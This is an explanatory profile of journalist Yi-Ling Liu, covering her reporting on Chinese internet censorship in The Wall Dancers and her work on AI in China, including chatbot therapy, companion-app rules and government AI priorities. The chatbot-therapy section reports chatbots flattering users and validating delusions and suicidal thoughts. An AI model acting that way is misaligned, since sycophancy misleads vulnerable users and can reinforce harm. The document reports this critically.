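# Yi-Ling Liu's reporting on China's internet and AI industry

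## Who is Yi-Ling Liu, and how does she report on China?

Yi-Ling Liu is a journalist from Hong Kong who writes about technology and society in China, mainly how people live with the Chinese internet and the state that controls it. More recently she has also written about artificial intelligence. Her book *The Wall Dancers: Searching for Freedom and Connection on the Chinese Internet*, which Knopf published on 3 February 2026, follows five people who have tested the limits of online life under censorship, including the founder of a gay dating app and a former censor. She lives in London and is journalist-in-residence at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

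### Career

Liu grew up in Hong Kong and studied at Yale University, where she wrote for the student newspaper. In 2017 she won a scholarship from the Overseas Press Club Foundation, an American charity that helps young reporters start work abroad. The award took her to the Associated Press's Hong Kong bureau, and she then freelanced in Beijing from 2018 to 2022, according to the foundation's *Yi-Ling Liu's book "The Wall Dancers" published*. During her Beijing years she was a visiting scholar at New York University's journalism institute. Its profile, *Yi-Ling Liu*, lists work for The Economist, The Guardian, Foreign Policy and the Los Angeles Review of Books, on subjects from hip-hop in the south-western city of Chengdu to live-streamers in the rural north-east. She won the Matthew Power Literary Reporting Award in 2019.

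New America, a think tank in Washington, made her a fellow in 2021 to work on the book. By then she was a columnist for Rest of World, a nonprofit publication that covers technology outside the West, and she later served briefly as its China editor. Ahmed reported in *Rest of World China editor set to depart* on 30 October 2023 that Liu was leaving to concentrate on the book, then due from Penguin Press. She then took the Tarbell post.

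### The Great Firewall and the Chinese platforms

The Great Firewall is China's system for blocking foreign websites, though people also use the name loosely for all of the country's online censorship and surveillance. The Communist Party began building the firewall in the late 1990s with some foreign help. Rebecca Liu (2026), in *Why We Misunderstand the Chinese Internet*, a review of *The Wall Dancers* for The Nation, recounts that the American company Cisco offered an adapted version of a product it sold to employers who wanted to keep staff off certain websites. The state can block sites because it controls the gateways between Chinese networks and the rest of the world. Every internet provider has to use these gateways, so people with an ordinary connection can't reach a site that is blocked there.

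In an interview with The Wire China, a news magazine, Yi-Ling Liu described the other forms of censorship that surround that filter. Regulators issue directives on what must not appear. Social media companies employ tens of thousands of moderators to delete posts one by one, and software does a growing share of this work, though it still involves human judgement. People who grow up with the system also know what is off limits and censor themselves. Anyone determined enough can "jump the wall" with a VPN, software that routes a connection through a server abroad, but Liu thinks the time, energy and resources this takes are enough to deter many people.

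Chinese companies have built their own internet behind the wall. Weibo is a site for short public posts, roughly like Twitter (now X). WeChat began as a messaging app, and people now use it for much of daily life, from group chats to payments. Zhihu is a question-and-answer site. ByteDance runs the short-video app Douyin inside China and created TikTok for users elsewhere. Xiaohongshu, also known in English as RedNote, was mostly a place for young women to discuss shopping and travel until a few years ago, but people now use it as a general search engine. DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao take the place of ChatGPT. Liu makes such comparisons herself but warns that the Chinese services are "definitely not equivalents" of the American ones.

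### Her articles

A long article on Blued, then China's largest gay dating app, did the most to shape her later work. The New York Times Magazine published it on 5 March 2020 as *How a Dating App Helped a Generation of Chinese Come Out of the Closet*. It told the story of the app's founder, Ma Baoli, who also goes by Geng Le, and of what the growth of China's internet economy had done for gay life there.

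In the same year WIRED ran her article *In China, GitHub Is a Free Speech Zone for Covid Information*. GitHub is an American site, owned by Microsoft, where programmers store and share code. China leaves it open because its own programmers depend on that code. According to Inverse's summary of her findings, Chinese users filled project folders on GitHub with personal accounts of the pandemic and with news articles, which they saved before censors could remove them elsewhere. Acker and Flamm support her main point in *COVID-19 Community Archives and the Platformization of Digital Cultural Memory*, which examines two such archives from early 2020 and describes them as efforts to protect knowledge from government censorship. Archiving was still risky even though GitHub was open. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the authorities detained Chen Mei after he had helped to preserve censored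 articles online.

In *China's "Involuted" Generation* (The New Yorker, 14 May 2021), Liu explained a slang word for being stuck in endless, pointless competition. The article spread widely online, and readers outside China wrote that they felt "involuted" too. *Planet TikTok* (The New York Review of Books, 9 July 2024) covered how the app had spread around the world and what would be lost if the United States banned it. She has also written about the protests in Hong Kong for Harper's.

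Liu explained her approach to her Rest of World column in New America's *It's a Dance. You Learn to be Nimble* (2021). She would take one incident that caught the mood of the moment and connect it to a larger structural problem. She used a protest by delivery workers for Meituan, a food-delivery company, to write about how algorithms exploit labour, and the popularity of a new psychology app to write about China's mental health crisis. She deliberately avoided "big-picture geopolitics".

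### Why access is difficult

Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for Rest of World, told Columbia Journalism Review in early 2025 that journalists from foreign outlets rarely get visas to China, and that China does not usually allow its own citizens to work as foreign correspondents at home. Most reporters on her beat therefore work from abroad, by phone and by following their subjects online.

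Sources may refuse to talk even when a reporter can reach them. "I sometimes joke that Chinese people don't talk," Zhou said. A Chinese founder with a successful product avoids publicity because attention is bad for business, whereas an American founder would go on television the next day. Chinese founders are especially nervous about English-language media because they expect a foreign reporter to fit whatever they say into a story about rivalry between the United States and China. They worry less about domestic outlets, which are mostly state-run and will not make them sound critical of the authorities.

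Liza Lin, a technology reporter at The Wall Street Journal, told Beketova (2026) that people in China can be detained for talking to a journalist. The authorities monitor messaging apps and try to find out who has spoken to the press. The definition of a state secret is vague and changes over time, and in a downturn it can include ordinary economic data. Chinese journalists face more of this risk than foreign journalists, who mostly risk being barred from the country.

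Reporters could once turn to documents when sources were too frightened to talk. When a contact told Lin that much of China's surveillance equipment came from Silicon Valley, she checked the claim against hundreds of government contracts that named the brands and specifications the police and other agencies wanted. Officials have since removed such contracts from public view. Lin has covered China from outside the country for the past six years, and she calls it "increasingly" a black box.

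Liu's choice of subject has spared her some of this. She told New America in 2021 that "everything is sensitive today", but that feminism and gay rights, two of her regular topics, ranked fairly low among the issues the state was sensitive about. She also had four years in Beijing, unlike many of her competitors. Even so, her dealings with Blued went much as Zhou would have predicted.

### How she reported the Blued story

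Liu became interested in Blued in 2018 or 2019, drawn to its founder, a policeman turned technology executive. She pitched a profile for The New York Times Magazine to the company's press team. In *Yi-Ling Liu on the Changing Chinese Web* (2026), a China Books Review transcript of a talk in New York, she recalled that the company politely said no after three weeks of negotiation.

After Ma refused to cooperate, Liu followed the example of Gay Talese, the American magazine writer who profiled Frank Sinatra in the 1960s by interviewing the people around the singer, who had refused to see him. She interviewed Blued's users, investors and former employees, as well as people in Beijing's gay community and advocacy groups who had no stake in the company. (In one retelling she says "employees" without the "former", but she told The Wire China that the people she spoke to did not work there.) She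 believes the refusal improved the article by turning what might have been an ordinary business profile into a portrait of the community that had grown up around the app. About a year after the refusal, once the article was in print, she approached Ma again, this time for the book, and he agreed. She thinks he agreed because he could see that she was not going away and that she cared about the story.

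Ma's consent changed the kind of reporting Liu could do. As a young man, Ma went to an internet café and read *Beijing Story*, an anonymous novel about a love affair between two men, and realised that he was not alone. He had told this story in public many times, usually in about two sentences. Liu had him go through it repeatedly, asking where the café was, where he had sat, who was beside him, when he walked out, what colour the sky was, and whether he had cried. She used his answers to write the scene in her book.

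"I wasn't doing investigative journalism, uncovering hidden scoops," Liu told Afra Wang in *We Are All Wall Dancers Now*. Most of her main subjects were already public figures of a kind, who had given interviews and posted about their lives. At the New York talk, she called herself a "scavenger" who gathers these scattered details and gets the people concerned to fill in the gaps. She spends months and sometimes years researching a subject's world before approaching that person. For the chapters on hip-hop, she interviewed at least a dozen artists besides Kafe Hu, the rapper the book follows, along with people who controlled access to the industry, and tracked everyone in a very large spreadsheet.

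### What the method can and cannot show

Reporting of this kind is good evidence of what control is like for the person under it. Eric Liu, the former censor in the book, started at Weibo in 2011 on a team of 120 people. The office lights stayed on around the clock, and one person might check 3,000 posts in an hour. A fatal train crash that year, and the public anger he then had to delete, turned him against the job. Researchers who count deleted posts from outside can measure how much disappears, but they can't learn how the work affected a censor.

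The scenes, though, depend on memory, often one person's. Ma's night in the café took place about two decades before Liu asked him about the sky, and he had told the story so often that his retellings may have replaced some of what he remembered. Her wide interviewing makes a false picture of the gay internet or the rap scene less likely, but it does much less to confirm a private moment that no one else witnessed. The Blued article, which she reported without the participation of Ma, its main character, was more reliable in this respect because no part of it depended on what he chose to tell her.

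A handful of portraits also can't show how common an experience is. In her review, Rebecca Liu notes that the people in the book are mostly young, educated and progressive, and wonders whether reading about them is like studying the United States through the leaders of the Democratic Socialists of America, a small left-wing group. The angry nationalist young men who are another large part of the Chinese internet appear only occasionally. Yi-Ling Liu deliberately chose people on the margins because she thought the most inventive behaviour was there, and she told The Wire China that she was "wary of generalization" about how the Firewall affects its users. Her cases are enough to refute the claim that everyone in China is either a dissident or a dupe. Finding out how many people live as her subjects do would take surveys, which have their own problems in China because people may not answer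 a stranger frankly.

Liu follows Chinese social media from London on Xiaohongshu, Weibo and Zhihu, but this does not close the gap because moderators have already screened the posts she reads.

Liu has even less access to the intentions of officials. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank, studied China's rules on recommendation algorithms, a subject close to one of her columns. It traced how food-delivery drivers, investigative journalists and academics had helped to shape one part of those rules, and concluded that the government had designed its algorithm regulations mainly to deal with problems at home. A finding like that requires following a policy from the first complaint to the final text, while Liu usually stays with the people who live under the rule. Even Eric Liu, the one person in her book who worked inside the censorship system, had a job at its lowest level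 and received directives that other people had written.

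## What does The Wall Dancers say about freedom and control online?

Liu argues in *The Wall Dancers* that life on the Chinese internet is a continuing negotiation with a state whose limits keep changing. Her metaphor comes from "dancing in shackles", a phrase Chinese journalists began using in the early 2000s for reporting under state constraints. Musicians, software engineers and science fiction writers later adopted it. Liu uses "wall dancer" to mean someone skilled at finding freedom or connection within the state's limits.

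Liu wanted a word to replace "dissident" that didn't suggest its opposite, the obedient subject, because the people she met sometimes challenged the state and sometimes obeyed it. She told Kuo (2026), in *Yi-Ling Liu on The Wall Dancers*, that such labels create binaries and "ossify" the outside view of China. Loyalty doesn't guarantee safety either. Afra Wang pointed out in her conversation with Liu that in 2024 Weibo banned Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist tabloid Global Times who is well known for defending the government.

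### The five people

Ma Baoli was a policeman in the northern province of Hebei who secretly ran a website for gay men before he founded the dating app Blued. He had learned in the police force how officials talk, which Liu considers essential to his survival. At the height of his success he shook hands with Li Keqiang, then China's premier, and told him that he ran a gay dating app. Li thanked him and called him "comrade", or *tongzhi* in Chinese, a Communist form of address that gay people had adopted as a word for themselves. Ma's skill with officials had won him their approval, but he had no way to hold the state to it, and he stepped down as regulation of technology companies tightened. In 2021 he led 800 people in a glass-walled office. By the end of the book, in a passage that Asian Review of Books' *"The Wall Dancers" by Yi-Ling Liu* quotes, he and a dozen friends are planning how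 to sell jackets and snacks from a cluttered office the size of a two-bedroom apartment.

Lü Pin began as a reporter at a state-run women's newspaper, where she learned about women's rights but felt stifled. She left to found Feminist Voices, which started as something like an email thread and became influential after she moved it to Weibo. Young activists found one another through it and campaigned against sexual harassment and domestic violence. In 2015 the government cracked down on five of them, who became known as the Feminist Five. Lü was in New York at the time and decided not to go home. Losing the publication was "like having a part of myself die before my eyes", she says in a line from *The Wall Dancers* that Publishers Weekly quotes. Officials had tolerated her work for years, so her case shows that past tolerance offers little protection when the limits change.

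The rapper Kafe Hu and the novelist Chen Qiufan, also known as Stanley Chen, had to deal with the state's interest in their art. Hu left a small town for Chengdu to make his name in hip-hop. The genre moved from the underground to national television, then went off the air for a time. Officials pressed rappers to sound more patriotic. Hu had once thought everything about America was amazing, but in 2020 he told Liu that he no longer needed the American dream and asked why Americans had elected Donald Trump.

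Chen, who also wrote fiction, took a job at Google in Beijing in 2008, two years before the company pulled out of China. In the mid-2010s the government began to promote science fiction as a display of Chinese imagination. According to the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons, publishers tell Chen what he may write about, and when he meets officials he stresses how the genre encourages innovation. His novel *Waste Tide*, set in a town that processes discarded electronics, depicts exploited migrant workers and corrupt officials, but readers can interpret it in several ways, so Chen does not have to say whom he opposes. Both careers suggest that the state can control an art form by supporting it, because artists who gain an audience have more to lose.

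Eric Liu, the Weibo censor, began to let through some posts he knew broke the rules. The 2011 train crash had unsettled him, and in 2015 a chemical warehouse explosion killed 173 people in Tianjin, his home city. He moved to the United States in 2020 and now edits a news site founded by a Chinese human rights activist. His story shows that the wall depends partly on the cooperation of bored, badly paid young people, some of whom have doubts.

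Two of the five are therefore in exile, and Rebecca Liu notes in her review that the others have chosen quieter lives away from the big cities. The dance metaphor doesn't quite fit these endings, because a dance suggests partners who respond to each other. Yi-Ling Liu's subjects adapted skilfully for years and still lost much of what they had built, because only the state could end the arrangement.

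### How control works

The filter that blocks foreign websites is the best-known layer of control, but most users find it no worse than traffic or air pollution. In *A Day in the Life of an Internet Censor*, an edited excerpt from the book, Liu (2026) cites a Harvard estimate that under 3 per cent of the population used VPNs or similar tools in 2010. Chinese services suited most people at least as well as the foreign ones. Campaigners had hoped that many more people would eventually bypass the filter, but the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) says recent analysis shows that fewer have done so than many campaigners expected.

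Inside the wall, control starts with orders that several state bodies send to the platforms. Activists nicknamed these bodies the Ministry of Truth, after George Orwell's *1984*. When a flash flood killed people in Beijing, the order was to reduce coverage, keep it positive and publish no criticism. In February 2011, anonymous posts called for a "Jasmine Revolution" like the revolt in Tunisia, and the authorities told platforms to delete a phrase about jasmine at once. Censors even removed videos of President Hu Jintao singing a folk song about the flower.

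There is no official master list of forbidden words. Each company has to compile its own from the orders it receives and keep it up to date, and the state can fine, suspend or close a company that falls behind. Weibo owed its early dominance partly to this system. During riots in Xinjiang in 2009, the authorities shut down several of its rivals for deleting posts too slowly, while Weibo carried only what official media had reported. Since companies can't tell exactly what is forbidden, they delete more than they are told to.

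Software sorts the posts before a person sees them. On Eric Liu's screen, a phrase such as "Tiananmen massacre" appeared in red and the system blocked it automatically. A milder word, such as "government", appeared in orange, and he had to decide what to do with the post. The pace of the job left him little more than a second for each one. He could delete a post, hide it from searches, ban its author or make it visible only to its author. In the last case, the author may never find out, because the post still looks published to them.

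Liu cites a Harvard study of hundreds of thousands of censored posts, which found that censors mainly aimed to stop people from acting together and left up some criticism of policy. This would explain why they also suppressed nationalist calls to boycott the French retailer Carrefour. But some of her own examples don't fit this finding, and suggest that censors also aim to spare the government embarrassment. The flood order banned criticism outright, and another order removed photographs that appeared to show local officials at an orgy.

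Users partly police their own speech. When Liu was a 15-year-old intern at a state publication in Beijing, an editor praised her article on Hong Kong literary magazines but asked her to remove any reference to June 4th, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. She already knew the subject was off limits, but this was the first time the rule had applied to her own words. Liu also describes a "speech tax", the patriotic things people say without believing them in order to protect themselves.

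Surveillance makes self-censorship more likely, because people the authorities can identify risk penalties ranging from a deleted account to financial ruin or arrest. Lü Pin was cautious about meeting in person, and Liu observes that the details that make a journalist's story vivid put an activist at greater risk. Anonymity has also become harder to keep. In December 2022, China's internet regulator told service providers to cut off anyone who had not confirmed their real identity.

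### How users answer it

Much of the resistance takes the form of wordplay, which is easy in Chinese because so many words sound alike. The best example in the book is "rice bunny". When the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment reached China, activists wrote its name as 米兔, the characters for "rice" and "rabbit", which sound like the English "me too" when read aloud (*mi tu*). A keyword filter checks written characters against a list, and these two are harmless words that people use when they write about food or pets.

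A company can add the pair to its list once its staff understand the joke, and learning new euphemisms was part of Eric Liu's job. A homophone therefore only delays censorship, giving people time to find each other and invent the next one. Someone who doesn't know the code is also unlikely to search for it. Even so, Yi-Ling Liu said in Literary Hub's *Yi-Ling Liu on Internet Censorship in China and the U.S* that the campaign revived a feminist movement that Lü Pin had thought might be over.

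Other jokes mocked the censors directly. Users pitted the "grass mud horse", an alpaca whose name sounds like an obscenity, against the "river crab", a symbol of censorship whose name sounds like "harmony". Protesters in the White Paper movement held up blank sheets, which left the authorities with no words to ban. Chinese speakers call this general approach "playing boundary ball", after the table tennis shot that clips the edge of the table.

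### Opening and tightening

Liu fits these struggles into a longer pattern that some scholars call *fang* and *shou*, "opening" and "tightening". The state loosens control when too much rigidity builds pressure for reform, and tightens it again when openness starts to threaten its power. For example, reform followed the Cultural Revolution, and the Tiananmen crackdown followed the relatively free late 1980s.

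China's early web grew during a period of opening. From the mid-1990s people gathered in chat rooms and on message boards, even as the state was building the firewall, and in 2008 the state lifted some blocks for the Beijing Olympics. Weibo then gave the public a national forum. On 23 July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people, and a passenger's plea for help was reposted more than 100,000 times within ten hours. Propaganda officials told the media, "Do not question. Do not elaborate. Do not associate." When a Weibo poll asked why workers had buried the wreckage, 98 per cent of more than 60,000 respondents chose "destruction of evidence". The censors could not keep up. The premier visited the site a week after the crash, and the government later admitted to "serious design flaws" and punished officials.

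People called this period the Weibo Spring. Liu's excerpt places it in 2011, but she told Afra Wang it was 2013, the year Xi Jinping became president, and that controls tightened afterward. The crackdown on the Feminist Five came in 2015. Fortune's *China Has Closed 13,000 Websites in the Past Three Years* (2017) gives a rough idea of the scale of enforcement in those years. According to Rebecca Liu, the book traces the tightening to 2018, when China abolished its two-term presidential limit, but the earlier arrests suggest it was well under way by then.

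The timetable was different for technology companies. In the mid-2010s the state was still encouraging founders to be bold, and venture capitalists were investing heavily. The authorities reversed course in 2020, when they stopped the stock market flotation of Ant, the payments company that Jack Ma founded. A wider crackdown on big technology companies followed in 2021, along with a campaign for "common prosperity". Liu believes the closing phase continues, with "micro-openings" around AI.

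Liu's cases describe several cycles, which don't always move together. Officials were encouraging science fiction writers and company founders in the same years that feminists were going to jail. The pattern also fits business better than political speech. In The Wire China's *Yi-Ling Liu on the Chinese Internet Dance* (2026), Liu says the wall is stronger and more rigid than ever. If political speech has had no real opening for more than a decade, it is hard to tell a long *shou* from a permanent change. She also gives causes outside China that a domestic cycle would leave out. The Arab Spring showed governments that digital tools could serve repression as well as revolt, and the 2008 financial crisis and Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance made the Western model less attractive.

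Rebecca Liu also reports the claim, from the end of the book, that the Chinese internet is shrinking because of censorship and automated moderation. Another review, BookLab's *The Wall Dancers*, says the number of websites fell from 5.3 million in 2017 to 3.9 million in 2022 and that a third of the pages had gone. The website figures are correct. China Daily's *Statistical Report on Internet Development in China* (2018) gives 5.33 million for December 2017, and *The 51st Statistical Report on China's Internet Development*, from CNNIC, which compiles the official statistics, gives 3.87 million for December 2022. However, that is a fall of about 27 per cent, and in websites rather than pages. The number of web pages rose from 282 billion in 2018 to 359 billion in 2022.

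The number of sites has partly recovered since then, to 4.46 million in 2024 and 4.38 million in 2025, according to CNNIC's *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), the 57th report in the same series. Forced closures can't explain much of the earlier fall, because the 13,000 sites that the state closed in three years equal less than 1% of the 1.46 million that disappeared over the next five. It is more likely that people moved from independent websites to a few large apps, since nearly all Chinese users now go online by phone. The move still matters for freedom, because every large app employs censors.

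The evidence of loss is better for the older web. The blogger He Jiayan searched for material from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s on well-known cultural figures. He concluded that nearly everything from the big portals and private sites of the Chinese internet's first decade had disappeared. China Media Project reported that moderators then deleted his essay.

### Are the American and Chinese internets converging?

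Liu said at the China Books Review talk that she was surprised by how far the American internet had come to resemble the Chinese one, and that this "was not how this book was supposed to end". She told Wang that "Americans are going to have to learn to be wall dancers, too." Her main example is Weibo and Twitter (now X). Around 2011 people expected both to spread free speech, but she now finds Weibo full of patriotic trolls, and fellow journalists call X a cesspool. She also sees the leaders of American technology companies aligning themselves with the Trump administration, much as Chinese companies have long depended on the Party's patronage.

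TikTok combines the two systems in one app. ByteDance agreed in January 2026 to transfer the American business to a group of American and international investors, and Liu asks whether the app now sits behind "new walls". Wang said that users who searched for "Epstein" after the change of ownership found an empty feed. An empty feed suggests censorship but can have other causes, and neither Wang nor Liu points to an order from anyone.

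The two systems still differ greatly in law. A Chinese platform that ignores an order to delete can lose its business. In the United States, the First Amendment generally prevents the government from ordering a company to remove lawful speech, and a company that receives such an order can sue. American officials can still apply pressure informally, which is hard to challenge in court because there may be no order to contest. Liu worries about this kind of pressure when she asks how employees should respond if a media company drops a talk show host for fear of political backlash.

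The risks to individual users differ even more. An American loses an audience if X hides their posts, while a Chinese user can be jailed for posting. DW's *China shuts down thousands of websites* quotes a 2017 finding by Freedom House, an American civil liberties monitor, that Chinese users had received sentences of five days to 11 years for sharing sensitive news and commentary. In April 2023 a Chinese court sentenced the lawyer and blogger Xu Zhiyong to 14 years for subversion. Rebecca Liu also compares the moderators, an overworked censor in Tianjin and one in San Francisco who serves a billionaire's whims. Their working days may be alike, but only the Tianjin censor is backed by a state that jails people for what they post.

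The press is another difference. He Jiayan's essay about the loss of old web pages also disappeared, while the Los Angeles Times could report on an investigation into censorship at TikTok.

When an audience member in New York asked Liu whether the Chinese internet was in some ways freer, she replied, "I want to say no." She doesn't claim that the two internets are equally unfree, but she thinks Chinese users are more aware of their walls, whereas Americans tend to assume they have none. She bases this on conversations, and awareness doesn't seem to lead many people to get around the wall, given how few use a VPN. Her claim is strongest as a warning about where American platforms are heading, because companies can grow close to a government long before any law changes.

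### Reception

The Orwell Foundation's *Finalists announced for The Orwell Prizes in Political Writing and Political Fiction* lists *The Wall Dancers* among eight finalists for the 2026 Orwell Prize for Political Writing, a British award. In the foundation's *The Wall Dancers* (2026), the judges called the book's story of censorship "not unfamiliar" but praised Liu for telling it through subcultures and the voices of Chinese people. The prize appears to have gone to another finalist, Andrey Kurkov's *Three Years on Fire*.

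Publishers Weekly called the book "incisive" and "empathetic". Kuo, who worked in Beijing's technology industry for much of the period, said reading it was like going back into rooms where he had once stood. His firsthand experience makes his praise good evidence that Liu has the atmosphere right, though he had also admired her work for years. Elizabeth Lawrence, a historian who reviewed the book for Asian Review of Books, thought Liu excelled at magazine-style profiles.

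The reviewers' main complaint was that the book leaves people out. Nataliia Sova, in Strange Horizons, wanted to know whether factory workers notice the censorship, how teachers use social media and what videos farmers watch. She also felt that Yi-Ling Liu too often saw China through its relationship with the United States, since all the main figures had at some point been fascinated by Western, mostly American, ideas. Rebecca Liu wanted more analysis of what the internet had meant to these people. She suggested that the excitement of the 2000s came partly from memories of the Cultural Revolution, when speaking in public could be disastrous.

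Lawrence pointed out that many users never test the limits because they get what they need from the censored internet. She thought the average user might be more like the young Eric Liu, who took the job at Weibo because he needed the money. She also thought it might take a disaster to make such people start doing so.

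## What does she report about AI in China and Chinese views of its risks?

Yi-Ling Liu's reporting on AI, like her book, usually begins with the people who live with the technology. *Young people in China are embracing AI therapy*, published by Rest of World on 6 October 2025, is about people who talk to chatbots about their troubles. Her May 2026 article for Transformer, an AI policy publication, dealt partly with what the Chinese government wants from AI.

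### Chatbots as therapists

Liu found that young people use chatbots because they save time and money and are more discreet than counsellors in a society where mental illness still carries a stigma. Professional help is scarce in China, so some of them may otherwise get no help. Her article presents cheap, friendly AI tools as a possible addition to professional care, but warns of overreliance and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user.

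Other reporters have met people with similar reasons. Holly Wang, a 28-year-old in the BBC's *'DeepSeek moved me to tears'*, began holding nightly "therapy sessions" with DeepSeek after the app's launch in January 2025. She talked about her grandmother's death, among other things, and thought the chatbot was better than the paid counselling she had tried. People's Daily Online's *Young Chinese workers are turning to AI for emotional support* (2026) describes Zhang Xinyu, a middle school teacher in the north-western city of Urumqi, who mainly wanted privacy. She was thinking of leaving a secure public-sector job. She found this awkward to discuss with colleagues and thought friends might not understand, so she told AI everything.

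Chatbots are sycophantic partly because companies train them on people's ratings of different answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. This is a particular problem in therapy. Chen, a therapist, told Sixth Tone, a Chinese state-owned magazine in English, that she sometimes has to confront clients, such as one who is secretly harming themselves, and deliberately make them uncomfortable so that they face what they have been avoiding. She thinks AI does the opposite and can reinforce destructive patterns. The same article describes Xiao Yun, who became deeply attached to the chatbot Doubao after being diagnosed with severe depression and moderate anxiety.

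Research supports Chen on this point, though therapists have an obvious interest in saying that software can't replace them. A group at Stanford lists Liu's article among the coverage of its work on chatbots and mental health. Ars Technica reported one of the group's studies in July 2025 under a headline saying that therapy bots "fuel delusions and give dangerous advice". In March 2026 the Financial Times reported further research, which found that chatbots often validate delusions and suicidal thoughts. These findings show that chatbots can fail badly with people who are seriously ill, but not whether Holly Wang would have been better off without DeepSeek. Answering that would take a comparison with similar people who had no chatbot, or who saw a counsellor.

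In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in seven Chinese provinces, cited by the American law and policy site Just Security, more than 20 per cent tended to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves. A similar share preferred chatting only with AI to chatting with real people. Liu, who is also concerned about attachment to AI, told The Wire China that social media "hacked our attention" and that AI is now "hacking our attachment patterns".

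### Rules for companions and chatbots

The Chinese government acted on this concern nine months after Liu's article appeared. A policy that took effect in July 2026 banned AI services "that lead to emotional dependence", according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). It mainly targeted AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. Fortune (2026) reported that platforms must now warn users about relying on them too heavily, and that no service may have "replacing social interaction" as an objective. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were among the companies that closed companion services. Yolanda Ma, an expert on AI governance, told Fortune that China has a tradition of paternalistic rules meant to prevent problems, and mentioned suicides by young Americans who had used AI companions.

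The closures hurt some of the people the policy was supposed to protect. Users told Sixth Tone they felt an "emotional void". The rules also did not end the habit Liu had described, because anyone can still confide in a general-purpose assistant. In late September, more than two months after the policy took effect, People's Daily Online reported that a growing number of young professionals were turning to AI for emotional support.

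Liu has said little about AI regulation. She told The Wire China in February 2026 that its governance tools set China apart, whereas the United States was "a free for all". As an example, she cited a government registry that she said tracks every generative AI tool available. This overstates the registry's reach. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require registration for public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, and they exempt tools that a company develops only for its own use.

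She drew a similar contrast in an August 2025 Rest of World article on driverless cars, comparing strong government backing and strict oversight in China with piecemeal laws and slower adoption in the United States. One forecast in the article puts the fully driverless share of China's new-car sales in 2030 at 20 per cent, and the share with advanced assisted driving at 70 per cent. If the forecast is right, strict rules will have done little to slow adoption, at least in an industry the state also supports.

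She has said even less about the censorship of chatbots, apart from observing that AI is automating the deletion of posts. The 2023 rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and the provider of a public chatbot must pass a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard for testing models before release requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a separate set of questions that the model should decline to answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample from the second set.

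Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which campaigns for press freedom, tested several Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie. RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI* concluded that they were "fed by propaganda" and that their design prevents users from getting around censorship. This censorship happens earlier than Eric Liu's did at Weibo, where the author and perhaps a few readers had seen a post before he deleted it. When a chatbot leaves a fact out of an answer, a user who doesn't already know the fact has no reason to notice.

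The government wants to control AI but also needs it to help the economy. The Carnegie Endowment argued in July 2025 that Chinese AI policy has moved between these two aims since 2017, depending on how leaders judged the country's technology and its economy. DeepSeek's success had restored their confidence in Chinese AI while the economy remained weak. It was the first time since 2017 that the two had moved in opposite directions, and Carnegie thought this would make policy harder to predict. Yi-Ling Liu's remark about "micro-openings" around AI during a long period of tightening fits this account well.

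### AI and dissent

Confiding in a chatbot may also have political effects. In a conversation with Liu about *The Wall Dancers*, Afra Wang argued that people who air a grievance in public can discover that others share it, which is often how protest starts, but nobody else hears what they tell a chatbot. Liu called this prospect "bleak" and cited the political philosopher Hannah Arendt on loneliness as the root of totalitarianism. Zhang, the teacher in Urumqi, is a small example, since she took her doubts about her job to a chatbot instead of to colleagues who might have shared them. But she had found it awkward to talk to her colleagues anyway, and neither Liu nor Wang offers evidence that people who confide in chatbots complain less in public.

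Liu also doubts that AI will create the kind of space that the web did in the late 1990s. Founders of Chinese start-ups and researchers at AI labs told her that AI products sit on top of an internet that a few companies already dominate. She compared this to putting up a building "on ByteDance's foundation". ByteDance runs both Douyin and Doubao, so a newcomer has to compete with a company that already has hundreds of millions of users. By contrast, Ma Baoli was able to start his website for gay men secretly while working as a policeman.

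DeepSeek only partly fits this description. It grew out of a hedge fund, not a social media platform, and it publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output. Anyone with suitable hardware can download them, change the model and run it without DeepSeek's involvement. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on which the original followed the Party line.

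This gives some support to Liu's hope that ordinary people will use the tools in ways that those in power haven't anticipated. Her example is "vibe coding", in which people make software by describing what they want to an AI model. In Made in China Journal's *Dancing in China's Digital Space* (2026), she describes an earlier case. Western music companies used to dispose of surplus tapes and CDs, which customs cut or punched holes in and discarded as plastic waste. Many of these *dakou* ("cut") discs reached the Pearl River Delta in southern China, where people found that most of the songs still played. Young listeners spent hours searching shops for them. Some future rappers first heard Eminem this way, and Liu credits the discs with helping to create China's underground music scene.

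The maker of a downloaded model, like the maker of a *dakou* disc, can't take it back or alter it from a distance. But most people use chatbots through an app, and its operator can change the answers overnight. Large models also need expensive hardware, and anyone in China who offered a modified one to the public would come under the registration rules. Tinkering may therefore give individuals more freedom without producing anything like the forums and chat rooms of the early web, where strangers could find one another.

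### What the government wants from AI

In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Liu argues that many people in Washington misread China's priorities when they assume it is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. The article draws on a forthcoming paper she wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell.

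Her best evidence is what the government has published. The AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the Internet+ plan of 2015, it aims to spread the technology through industry. Its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu reads this wording as cautious and thinks it commits the country to no particular approach. Officials at China's main economic planning body have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told her that the Party has long asked what a technology can do for its goals over the next five years.

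The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which Liu considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. This is good evidence against a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project, but much weaker evidence against a race between companies. The American government hasn't centralised computing power either, yet companies such as OpenAI are trying to build AGI.

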